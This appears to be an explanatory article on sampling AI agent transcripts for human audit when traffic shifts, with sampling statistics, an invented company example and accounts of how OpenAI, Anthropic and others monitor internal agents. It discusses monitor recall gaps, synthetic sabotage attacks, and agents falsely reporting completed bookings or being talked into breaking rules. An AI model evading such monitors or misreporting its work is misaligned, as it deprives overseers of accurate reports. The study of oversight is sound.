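# How to choose which AI agent transcripts human reviewers read when traffic changes

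## What is a transcript audit for, and how does a change in traffic upset it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment system, so that it can work through a task in many steps. Every session leaves a transcript, which is the full record of the user's requests, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. In a transcript audit, people read some of these transcripts and judge whether the agent followed its operator's rules. A failure is a transcript that a careful reviewer would judge to break a stated rule or standard, and the failure rate is the share of all transcripts that are failures.

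A pass rate shows how often agents fail but not why, so in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* the UK's AI Security Institute examined transcripts of 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which would have looked like inability from the pass rate alone. Reading transcripts is slow, however, and many of these were as long as a novel.

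Even a full transcript can mislead a hasty reader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end a session by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A reviewer therefore has to read the tool results as well as the conversation, and a few failures may not show up in either.

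The review budget is the number of transcripts that people can read in a given period. Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a week and its staff can read 1,000 of the transcripts, or one in a thousand. (The company and its figures are invented.) To cover the rest, the company runs a monitor, an automated system that scores every transcript for risk. The monitor is often a language model itself. It flags a transcript when the score is above the alert threshold, and its recall is the share of all failures that it flags.

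Monitors have not replaced human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The figure is a rough guide, because the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks and human evaluation covers more than reading transcripts.

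### What the readers are after

To estimate its failure rate across all traffic from a sample, a team must know each transcript's inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed in advance, that the transcript goes to review. Content moderation teams measure a similar rate, called prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content that broke a given policy. A post with a million views therefore has far more weight than a post with ten, whereas a failure rate for agents counts each session once.

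User complaints are a poor substitute for such a measurement. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported, that some users do not report content they were looking for, and that rare categories get too few reports to show a trend. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaints about agents have the same problem, since a user who talks an agent into breaking a rule has little reason to complain about it.

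Engineers fixing a fault, by contrast, need as many examples of it as the budget allows, and most of a representative sample is of no use to them. At the invented company's initial failure rate of 0.28%, a thousand transcripts picked at random will contain about three failures. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise developers looking for a rare failure to search for signs that accompany it, such as a particular sequence of tool calls, repeated attempts or an unusually long session. A batch chosen this way may contain many failures, but its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in all traffic.

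Checking the monitor requires another selection of transcripts, because a monitor can both raise false alarms and miss problems. Reviewers find the false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, but they can find the misses only by reading unflagged ones, and they need an estimate of the misses to calculate recall. Finding misses takes a lot of reading, because nearly all of the traffic is unflagged and most of that is fine. Anthropic nonetheless treats human judgement as the reference for calibrating automated graders, which are also monitors.

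Reviewers also read transcripts to find kinds of failure that nobody has listed. A monitor built to detect known faults is poorly suited to this. Husain and Shankar warn that a classifier favours problems it already "knows how to find", and advise keeping some random transcripts in every batch. Anthropic recommends reading a sample every week. It says manual reading catches subtle faults that automated checks miss, but concedes that coverage is uneven and that tired reviewers give a worse signal. For discovery, variety matters more than quantity. The fiftieth example of a familiar failure adds nothing new, though it might help an engineer test a repair.

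One sample can sometimes serve more than one of these aims, as long as the team doesn't treat the reason for selecting a transcript as a verdict on it. Pinterest's system, for example, uses risk scores to make suspicious content more likely to be sampled, but it never treats a score as a label, and it corrects its prevalence estimate for the uneven selection.

### Ways of drawing the sample

Most plans for spending a review budget build on one of four rules, or on a mixture of them.

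- Random sampling gives every transcript the same chance of selection. With 1,000 reviews for 1,000,000 sessions, each inclusion probability is 0.1%.
- Stratified sampling divides the sessions into non-overlapping groups, called strata, before anyone picks a transcript. The team then draws a set number at random from each stratum, so that a small group cannot drop out of the sample by bad luck.
- Risk-weighted sampling gives transcripts with high monitor scores a larger inclusion probability, while every other transcript keeps some chance above zero. To recover the overall failure rate, the team applies inverse-probability weighting, which means counting each reviewed transcript as one divided by its inclusion probability.
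- Uncertainty-driven sampling sends reviewers the transcripts with the highest uncertainty scores, that is, those where a model is least sure whether it is looking at a failure. It belongs to active learning, a family of machine-learning methods in which people label the cases that would most improve the system's next update.

Risk-weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, differs from reading the top of the alert queue, though the two are easy to confuse. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) requires every item to have an inclusion probability above zero. Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts break that condition, because unflagged transcripts then have no chance of selection. Weighting can't correct for their absence, since the weight would be one divided by zero.

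The more elaborate rules are attractive because errors can be rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested their method on six datasets. On one of these, a proprietary set of about 342,000 cases, the deployed classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time. At error rates that low, plain random sampling uses nearly all of a fixed human-labeling budget on cases the classifier got right.

### How the mix of sessions moves the failure rate

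A traffic shift is a change in who uses the agent or what they ask of it, and so in the mix of sessions. Its effect on the failure rate follows from one identity. Divide the sessions into groups that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Write s for a group's share of all sessions and r for the failure rate within the group. The overall failure rate R is then

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

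or, in words, the sum over groups of share times group rate. It is a form of the law of total probability and holds exactly, whatever the groups are. A company can usually count the shares from its logs at no cost in reviews, if the logs record what kind of session each one was. The group rates are what it needs readers for.

Before the shift, 90% of the invented company's sessions are coding and 10% are purchasing, where the agent buys things for the user. After the shift, coding falls to 60%, purchasing rises to 30%, and the remaining 10% is customer support, which the agent did not handle before. Total volume stays at 1,000,000 sessions a week and the review budget at 1,000.

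| Kind of session | Share before | Share after | Failure rate in the group | Failures a week before | Failures a week after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 90% | 60% | 0.2% | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Purchasing | 10% | 30% | 1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Customer support | none | 10% | 3% | none | 3,000 |
| All sessions | 100% | 100% | 0.28% before, 0.72% after | 2,800 | 7,200 |

The overall rate before the shift is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.72%, which is 2.6 times as high, although no existing group got worse.

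Demographers met this problem long ago, because a country with an ageing population can see its death rate climb while people of every age live longer. A method named after Kitagawa, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* sets beside a similar technique, splits the difference between two overall rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the group rates. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies it to changes in mothers' ages and in multiple births. With a prime marking the later period, the formula is

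R′ − R = Σ (s′ − s) × (r + r′)/2 + Σ (r′ − r) × (s + s′)/2

The first sum is the change that would have occurred if only the shares had moved, and the second is the change due to the group rates.

In the example, coding and purchasing add nothing to the second sum because their failure rates don't change. Customer support has no earlier rate, so the natural assumption is that its sessions would also have failed 3% of the time before. Under that assumption, the whole rise of 0.44 percentage points comes from the change in traffic composition. The decline of coding subtracts 0.06 points, the growth of purchasing adds 0.20, and the arrival of customer support adds 0.30.

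Such a shift affects every use of the audit. The estimate of 0.28% is out of date, even if it was accurate when the team made it. Engineers who keep looking for coding faults are now working on a sixth of the failures. Any existing measurement of the monitor's recall applies to the earlier mix of traffic, and customer support may bring failures that nobody has listed.

### Other changes that look the same from outside

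In machine learning, a change in the mix has several names. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term sub-population shift when the same groups appear in new proportions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) uses the broader term covariate shift when the kinds of cases change but the relation between a case and its correct label does not. The growth of purchasing fits both terms, but customer support fits only covariate shift because it was not part of the traffic before.

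A failure rate can also change within a group, even if the mix of traffic stays the same. The company might install a new version of the underlying model, or a tool might start returning bad data. Pan and colleagues report that newer models can break the workflows around an agent, and that one team they interviewed ran older models alongside the new ones for this reason. Suppose the invented company's traffic had stayed at 90% coding and 10% purchasing while the failure rate in coding rose from 0.2% to about 0.69%. The overall rate would again have been 0.72%. The right response would then be to repair the coding agent, but that repair would do almost nothing about the failures caused by the shift in the table.

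The two effects can also cancel out. If purchasing's failure rate doubled to 2% while its share fell from 10% to 5%, the overall rate would rise only from 0.28% to 0.29%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. Despite the small gap, some subgroup of patients may be seriously harmed.

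Whether a shift counts as a change in the mix or in a group's failure rate depends partly on how finely the team divides its groups. González and colleagues describe a similar problem in ecology, where plankton are counted in broad classes and a class often grows because of a single species that nobody counts separately. Purchasing, for example, might consist of office supplies, where the agent rarely fails, and air travel, where it often does. More requests for flights would raise purchasing's failure rate even if the agent handled each kind of purchase as well as before. A rise in a group's failure rate is therefore a reason to check the mix inside the group before blaming the agent.

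The third possibility is that the sessions and the agent stay the same but the company changes what counts as a failure. Researchers call this concept shift. The effect can be large. In the product reviews that González and colleagues used in their experiments, about 16% of some 7.8 million book reviews had one or two stars. Counting three-star reviews as negative too raises the negative share to about 26%, although the reviews themselves haven't changed. An agent operator makes the same kind of change when it decides that purchases above some price now need the user's explicit consent.

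In *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube told readers that its estimate of the share of views going to rule-breaking videos might rise for a while after a policy update, because some content newly counts as violating. Pinterest judges each item under the policy in force on the day. It also keeps numbered versions of its policies and occasionally relabels old samples so that figures from different periods stay comparable. An agent company can similarly have reviewers reread some old transcripts under the new rule. This uses part of the review budget, but a jump in the failure rate after a rule change is hard to interpret without it.

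A larger sample would not resolve these ambiguities. Dobi and colleagues found that in many of Pinterest's policy areas, day-to-day swings in prevalence came less from sampling error than from shifts in topic mix and the quality of labelling decisions, including how labellers interpreted ambiguous cases. Where labelling quality was the limiting factor, adding more labels did not by itself make the prevalence estimate more convincing.

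### What happens to the monitor

In the invented company, the monitor flags 2% of sessions in both periods, or 20,000 a week, twenty times what the staff can read. Its recall is 70% before the shift. There are two cases to consider after the shift, one in which recall stays at 70% and one in which it falls to 30%.

Recall might hold if failures in customer support resemble those the monitor already catches, such as the agent taking an action without permission. It might fall if they look different, as when a courteous, fluent reply misstates the refund policy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes a change in a model's performance to three sources, all of which could affect a monitor. Familiar but harder cases may become more common, as purchasing does here. The relation between the features of a case and the right answer may change, so that old warning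 signs no longer indicate failure. Or the model may do badly on cases that were rare or absent in its training, which could well include customer support.

Recall is also an average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the failures. It can fall because failures have moved to a group where the monitor was always weak, even if the monitor has not got worse in any group. The company could not tell from the length of its alert queue whether the failures had moved or the monitor had got worse, because the queue holds 20,000 transcripts a week either way.

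## How much does agent traffic change, and how are transcripts chosen for review now?

The invented company's shift moves 30% of its sessions out of coding. Use of Claude Code, a real coding agent, shifted by a little over half as much in seven months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Those two gains alone total about 17 percentage points.

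A model read each transcript and chose which of nine kinds of work best described the session's aim. Anthropic compared these labels with telemetry, the technical log that the software keeps of every session. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This check can't confirm the fall in fixing, though, because repairs and new features both change code. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

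### Changes in users, tasks and timing

Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, has been gaining new kinds of users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex at organisations has grown 189-fold since August 2025, a multiple that is so large mainly because few used it at the start. According to *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026), just above 0% of active ChatGPT and Codex users at organisations outside OpenAI used Codex that August, compared with about 17% in June 2026.

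The Codex researchers used an automated classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use, then gave each user their most common label over 30 days. This is reasonable for counting people but less suitable for planning an audit, because a programmer who starts asking for contract summaries still counts as a developer until other work becomes their most common label. An agent company that wants to know how much of its traffic comes from each kind of use should label sessions rather than users.

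Tasks have become longer too. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated the durations, and a user needs only one such request in a month to count, so the share of sessions with tasks this long must be lower. Longer tasks probably produce longer transcripts, so a team that can read 1,000 transcripts a week before traffic changes may not be able to read as many afterwards with the same staff.

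Chat products have a longer record than agents. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of usage. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, compared November 2025 with February 2026. It drew on a million conversations from Anthropic's chat site and its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products, and used a model to match them to a standard list of occupational tasks. On the chat site, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The report attributes part of the change to students' winter holidays and part to an influx of casual users. On the API, the shares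 of automated sales outreach and automated financial trading each at least doubled.

Traffic shifts when new customers arrive, but also when existing users try new tasks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. It also reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users, which matters if an audit's reviewers read only English. A product launch can also shift traffic. After OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

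Some changes reverse within days. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June edition of the Economic Index, whereas earlier editions used a single week. Personal use was about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May, and had dropped sharply by 16 April. A team that compares transcripts from a Tuesday and a Saturday will find a shift that recurs every week. Sampling whole weeks, as the invented company does, removes this weekly pattern, but tax season will still make some weeks differ from others.

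The measured mix of traffic also depends on whether tool calls or sessions are counted. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of about a million tool calls sampled from the API. Anthropic counted calls because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. An agent that edits a file a hundred times therefore counts a hundred times as much as one that makes a single booking, so the 50% is not a share of sessions and should not be used in the formula for the overall failure rate. The company that runs an agent can usually measure shares of sessions better than its model supplier can, because it has the complete sessions.

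### What developers disclose about human review

Even the companies that build these agents can't read everything the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half their working week.

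OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of how it chooses transcripts for review. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, that examines the sessions of coding agents used by the company's staff. The monitor processes the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning, and assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It covers more than 99.9% of the traffic, and the rest comes mostly from unusual or local set-ups.

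Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, which went to safety and security staff, and no real session reached the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the moderate alerts came from no more than one session in 20,000. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards, so the proportion from ordinary work was lower.

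OpenAI's design sends people only the sessions that look problematic, and Tarre mentions no random sample of the others. The 1,000 alerts can show what kinds of trouble the monitor finds, and OpenAI says it improved its safeguards as a result. But the count is low, either because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses most failures, and the alerts alone can't show which.

### Why employee reports don't establish recall

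According to OpenAI, its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an outside review by the research institute GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence of high recall if employees notice only obvious cases. OpenAI's account gives this objection some support because the monitor also found incidents that would probably have gone unnoticed, which means the employee reports were an incomplete list of failures.

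The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the share of all failures that people report, and let q be the monitor's recall among the failures that nobody reports. If the monitor flags every reported failure, then

recall = p + (1 − p) × q

The employee comparison contains no information about q. Suppose users of the invented company's agent report 200 of the 7,200 failures in a week after the shift, and the monitor has flagged all 200. Then p is 2.8%, and the company knows only that recall is at least 2.8%. The monitor could have caught 4,840 of the other 7,000 failures, for a recall of 70%, or only 1,960, for a recall of 30%, and its record on the reported failures would be the same.

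Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals in one catch and count the marked ones in the next, assuming that a marked animal is as likely to be caught the second time as any other. Reported failures break the corresponding assumption if what makes a failure easy for an employee to notice, such as a deleted file, also makes it easy for a monitor to notice. The comparison then overstates the monitor's recall.

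OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many failures its monitor misses in varied real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on an exercise in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI notes that the exercise is easier than real use in several respects.

Any estimate from those five months would also soon have been out of date. Johnston and colleagues found that in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of AI-generated text rose from about 20% to 75% within a month, starting in early April 2026. The rise began just after OpenAI published its account of the monitor and coincided with a company-wide push to adopt Codex, which included training sessions. A monitoring team that knew of such a plan could have set aside reviews for the new work before it arrived.

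### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions. GovAI reports that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer, although later filters can discard a flagged transcript. Reviewers could therefore catch far fewer attacks than the monitors flag. In an invented example, if a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept half of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of the attacks they received, people would catch only 36% of all the attacks. GovAI asks companies to report the share of attacks that reach reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It adds that neither figure means much unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

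GovAI describes human review at both companies as the examination of flagged activity. It mentions no random sample of unflagged transcripts at either company, and none of its five recommendations would have companies disclose whether they take one. Anthropic advises other developers to read a sample every week, but that advice does not describe how Anthropic checks its own staff's agents.

GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about this kind of monitoring. By GovAI's account, then, Google and Microsoft have not disclosed how they select transcripts from their internal agents, or whether they select any at random.

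Google has told outsiders more in private. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, non-public information about how they monitor their internal agents. Microsoft did not take part. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information, and they could withdraw without public notice before approving its release. METR says it found no unmarked redaction important to its conclusions. The report examined whether agents could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, which doesn't show how often they fail at ordinary work. Its summary includes no figures on how many transcripts people read or how they chose them.

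### Privacy and summaries of groups

Both privacy and staff time limit review. OpenAI defends passing on only suspicious sessions partly on privacy grounds, since most employees are then spared having a colleague read their work. Random sampling exposes more people whose sessions went well. In the invented company after the shift, about 993 of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would contain no failure, so reviewers would read the private business of about 993 users to find about seven problems. But without reading a random sample, the company could not measure how many failures the monitor misses.

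The usage studies avoided most of this conflict by not having people read the messages. The AI Institute at Harvard Business School quotes the ChatGPT study: "no member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages". UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that when the researchers used a secure "clean room", they received only aggregated results for groups of at least 100 users.

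Anthropic's study of tool calls also described what was in the traffic. A model scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. The system then grouped similar actions into clusters, left out any cluster with too few calls or customers, and averaged the scores for the rest. Researchers could see without opening any records that one cluster consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average risk of 2.2.

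An agent company could use such summaries to notice customer support appearing in its traffic and measure its share. It would then need human review only to find out how often those sessions fail. But the features that protect users also hide some failures. The minimum size removes small clusters, where a new use by a single customer would first appear. Averages also hide rare events. If 997 of the 1,000 actions in a cluster score 1 for risk and three score 10, the average is 1.03. Summaries also can't establish what really happened. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its agents ordered went through, and privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

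The Codex estimates of task length came from individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. If an agent company also reviews only the sessions of users who have agreed, everyone else's transcripts have no chance of being selected, just as unflagged transcripts have none when reviewers read only alerts. If customers who send purchasing requests refuse more often than those who send coding requests, the company could still correct for the mix by counting all sessions in its logs. However, it could not correct for a difference in failure rates between users who agree and users who refuse within the same kind of work.

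## What can a simple random sample show?

A computer draws a simple random sample from a list of the week's sessions, and reviewers read the sampled transcripts. The share they judge to be failures is the estimate of the week's failure rate. By chance, the estimate will be too high in some weeks and too low in others, but it is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the computer could have drawn is the true rate.

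Suppose a week has N sessions, of which F are failures, and reviewers read a simple random sample of n transcripts. Each session has an n/N chance of being in the sample, so the expected number of failures in the sample is F × n/N. Dividing by n gives F/N, so the sample's expected failure rate equals the week's failure rate.

This argument doesn't depend on the kinds of session, their shares or the monitor's scores, so the method needs no adjustment when traffic shifts. After the shift at the invented company, a random sample of 1,000 sessions contains on average 600 coding sessions with 1.2 failures, 300 purchasing sessions with 3 and 100 customer support sessions with 3, for a total of 7.2 failures, or 0.72%. If the team had kept a quota of 900 coding and 100 purchasing transcripts to match the old mix, it would have found 2.8 failures on average and seen no change.

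The argument assumes that every session is on the list and that reviewers read every transcript the computer picks. New kinds of traffic are the most likely to be missing from the list. If customer support ran on a separate system whose sessions never reached the list, the failure rate estimated from a random sample would be about 0.47%. Reviewers create a similar gap if they put off the longest transcripts and never read them.

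### How far off the estimate may be

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample estimate and the true value. For a simple random sample it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the failure rate and n the number of reviews. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for tests of language models in which each answer is right or wrong. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points at the old rate of 0.28% and 0.27 points at the new rate of 0.72%. The total number of sessions doesn't appear in the formula. A company with a hundred times the traffic would need practically the same number of reviews for the same precision.

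The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval has zero width when every result is the same. Before the shift, the invented company's random sample of 1,000 contains no failures in about 6% of weeks. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the team were certain that the agent never fails.

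The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids this. Its lower end is the failure rate at which the team would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many failures as it did, and its upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding at most that many. For 7 failures in 1,000 reviews, the exact interval runs from 0.28% to 1.44%, and its lower end is almost exactly the old failure rate. The usual formula gives 0.18% to 1.22%.

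Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer Wilson's interval, which here runs from 0.34% to 1.44%. Their simulations used at most 100 cases, with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so they are only indirect evidence about rare failures in 1,000 transcripts. For an audit, an interval that is slightly too wide is probably safer than one that is slightly too narrow.

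If reviewers find no failures in n transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. (The exact two-sided interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, because it leaves only 2.5% on each side.) If reviewers find no failures in 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures a week at the invented company. The limit for a single group is much weaker. If the sample included about 100 customer support transcripts and none had failures, the failure rate in customer support could still be as high as 3%, its actual rate.

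Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The second question applies to transcripts too, because reviewers who skip the tool results will find no false claims about bookings, however many sessions they read. The rule also gives only an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

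### How large a change it can detect

Suppose the invented company compares one week before the shift with one week after. Its reviewers would find about three failures in the first week's sample and about seven in the second's. The true rates differ by 0.44 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.17² + 0.27²), or about 0.32 points. The change is about 1.4 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

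A power calculation shows how many reviews would be enough. Power is the chance that a test detects a change of a given size. For two independent samples of n transcripts each, with true rates p₁ and p₂, a power of 80% and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise in the failure rate from 0.28% to 0.72%, n is about 4,000 reviews in each week, four times the budget. With 1,000 reviews a week, the test would detect that rise less than 30% of the time. The failure rate would have to reach about 1.4%, five times its old level, for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the change within a week.

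Miller uses a formula of this kind to compare two models that answer the same questions. Using the same questions removes some of the noise because both models tend to do worse on the same ones. Two weeks of traffic contain different sessions, so comparing them doesn't reduce noise in this way. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can calculate power from a formula or by simulation. Simulation is the better choice when a week has only a few failures.

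Reviews from before the shift, however, make a change easier to detect. A team that has read 1,000 random transcripts a week for the twelve weeks before the shift has a fairly precise baseline, and three weeks of reviews afterward would then have about 78% power. This requires the team to have started before it knew a shift was coming. Testing for a change every week also raises the risk of a false alarm unless the team corrects for the repeated tests.

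### Sessions from the same customer

Sessions from the same user or customer tend to succeed or fail together because they share instructions, tools and habits. For example, if a customer's set-up gives the agent an outdated refund policy, most of that customer's refund sessions will fail. Reviewers then learn less about the agent from ten of that customer's transcripts than from ten transcripts from different customers.

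The design effect measures the loss of precision. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives the formula by the statistician Kish, which in the notation used here is

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of reviewed transcripts per customer, and DEFF is the factor by which the squared standard error grows. The correlation ρ is 0 if two sessions from the same customer are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all of a customer's sessions turn out the same way. If the invented company read ten transcripts from each of 100 customers and ρ was 0.1, DEFF would be 1.9. The standard error after the shift would rise from 0.27 to 0.37 points, and the 1,000 reviews would give the same precision as about 526 independent ones.

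The size of the effect varies widely. Miller measured it on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10% on the other.

A team needs the correction when it picks customers first and then reads several sessions from each, or when it wants to predict how the agent will do next month with other customers. If the computer draws individual sessions from the whole week's list, the ordinary standard error is right for that week's failure rate, however alike each customer's sessions are. One large customer with a faulty set-up could account for a whole week's rise in failures. The rise would be real, but it would be poor evidence that the agent had got worse for everyone else.

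A company with only a few big customers has a harder problem, because the usual corrections are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Counting sessions, users or actions

A random sample of sessions shows how often a session goes wrong. To learn how many people experienced a failure, a team has to sample users and look at all of each sampled user's sessions from the period. To learn what share of the agent's actions broke a rule, such as one about permissions, the team has to sample actions.

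Counting users instead of messages can change the result several-fold. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A user counts after one such message, even if most of their other messages are ordinary. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures significantly.

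The failure rate per session doesn't determine what share of users met a failure. Suppose the invented company has 100,000 users and 7,200 failures a week after the shift. If each failure happened to a different user, 7.2% of users met one that week. If 720 users met ten each, the share is 0.72%, with the same failure rate per session. Picking users at random and reading one session from each would give a third measure, in which a user with one session counts as much as a user with 500.

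### How Facebook and YouTube sample views

Social media companies have for years used random samples to measure harm, and they usually count views. Facebook compares the resulting prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The sample includes harmful posts that nobody reported and no system detected.

This is why Facebook prefers prevalence to its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech, Facebook (2021) put that rate at over 97%, but conceded that the rate doesn't show what the company is missing.

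Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes how Meta draws simple random or stratified samples of views on Facebook and Instagram. At least two people judge each item, and a third breaks any tie. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.05% of Facebook views for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a limit that low would take about 6,000 reviews without a single violation. Meta samples only from the parts of the two platforms that account for more than 90% of views. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined and approved Meta's controls and calculations, but it gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled the content correctly.

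A random sample alone can show that a rate has risen, but not whether the content or the reviewing changed. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026 because of events in the world. A random sample should register that kind of shift. But Meta's earlier *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) showed nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewers' training and workflow.

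Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues against reporting hate speech as a share of views, because a tiny share hides how much of it people see. It estimates 577,430 hateful views a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users, or nearly six per person. The point is fair, but the institute's worldwide total of 5.8 billion views doesn't follow from its own figures. At the Australian rate, three billion users would see about 17 billion.

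YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, leaves out spam. YouTube sorts views into five strata, mostly by a risk score, and samples at random within each. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an outside assessment that Google commissioned and paid for, judged the method statistically sound. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, read internal documents, questioned YouTube's staff and found in tests on made-up data that more strata would not help much. Barnett did not evaluate the details of the risk classifier or the quality of the human reviews, and had no access to the underlying data or the code.

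The assessment therefore supports YouTube's sampling design more than its published numbers. YouTube reported a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points that accounts only for chance variation in sampling. Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which seems to be the margin of error instead.

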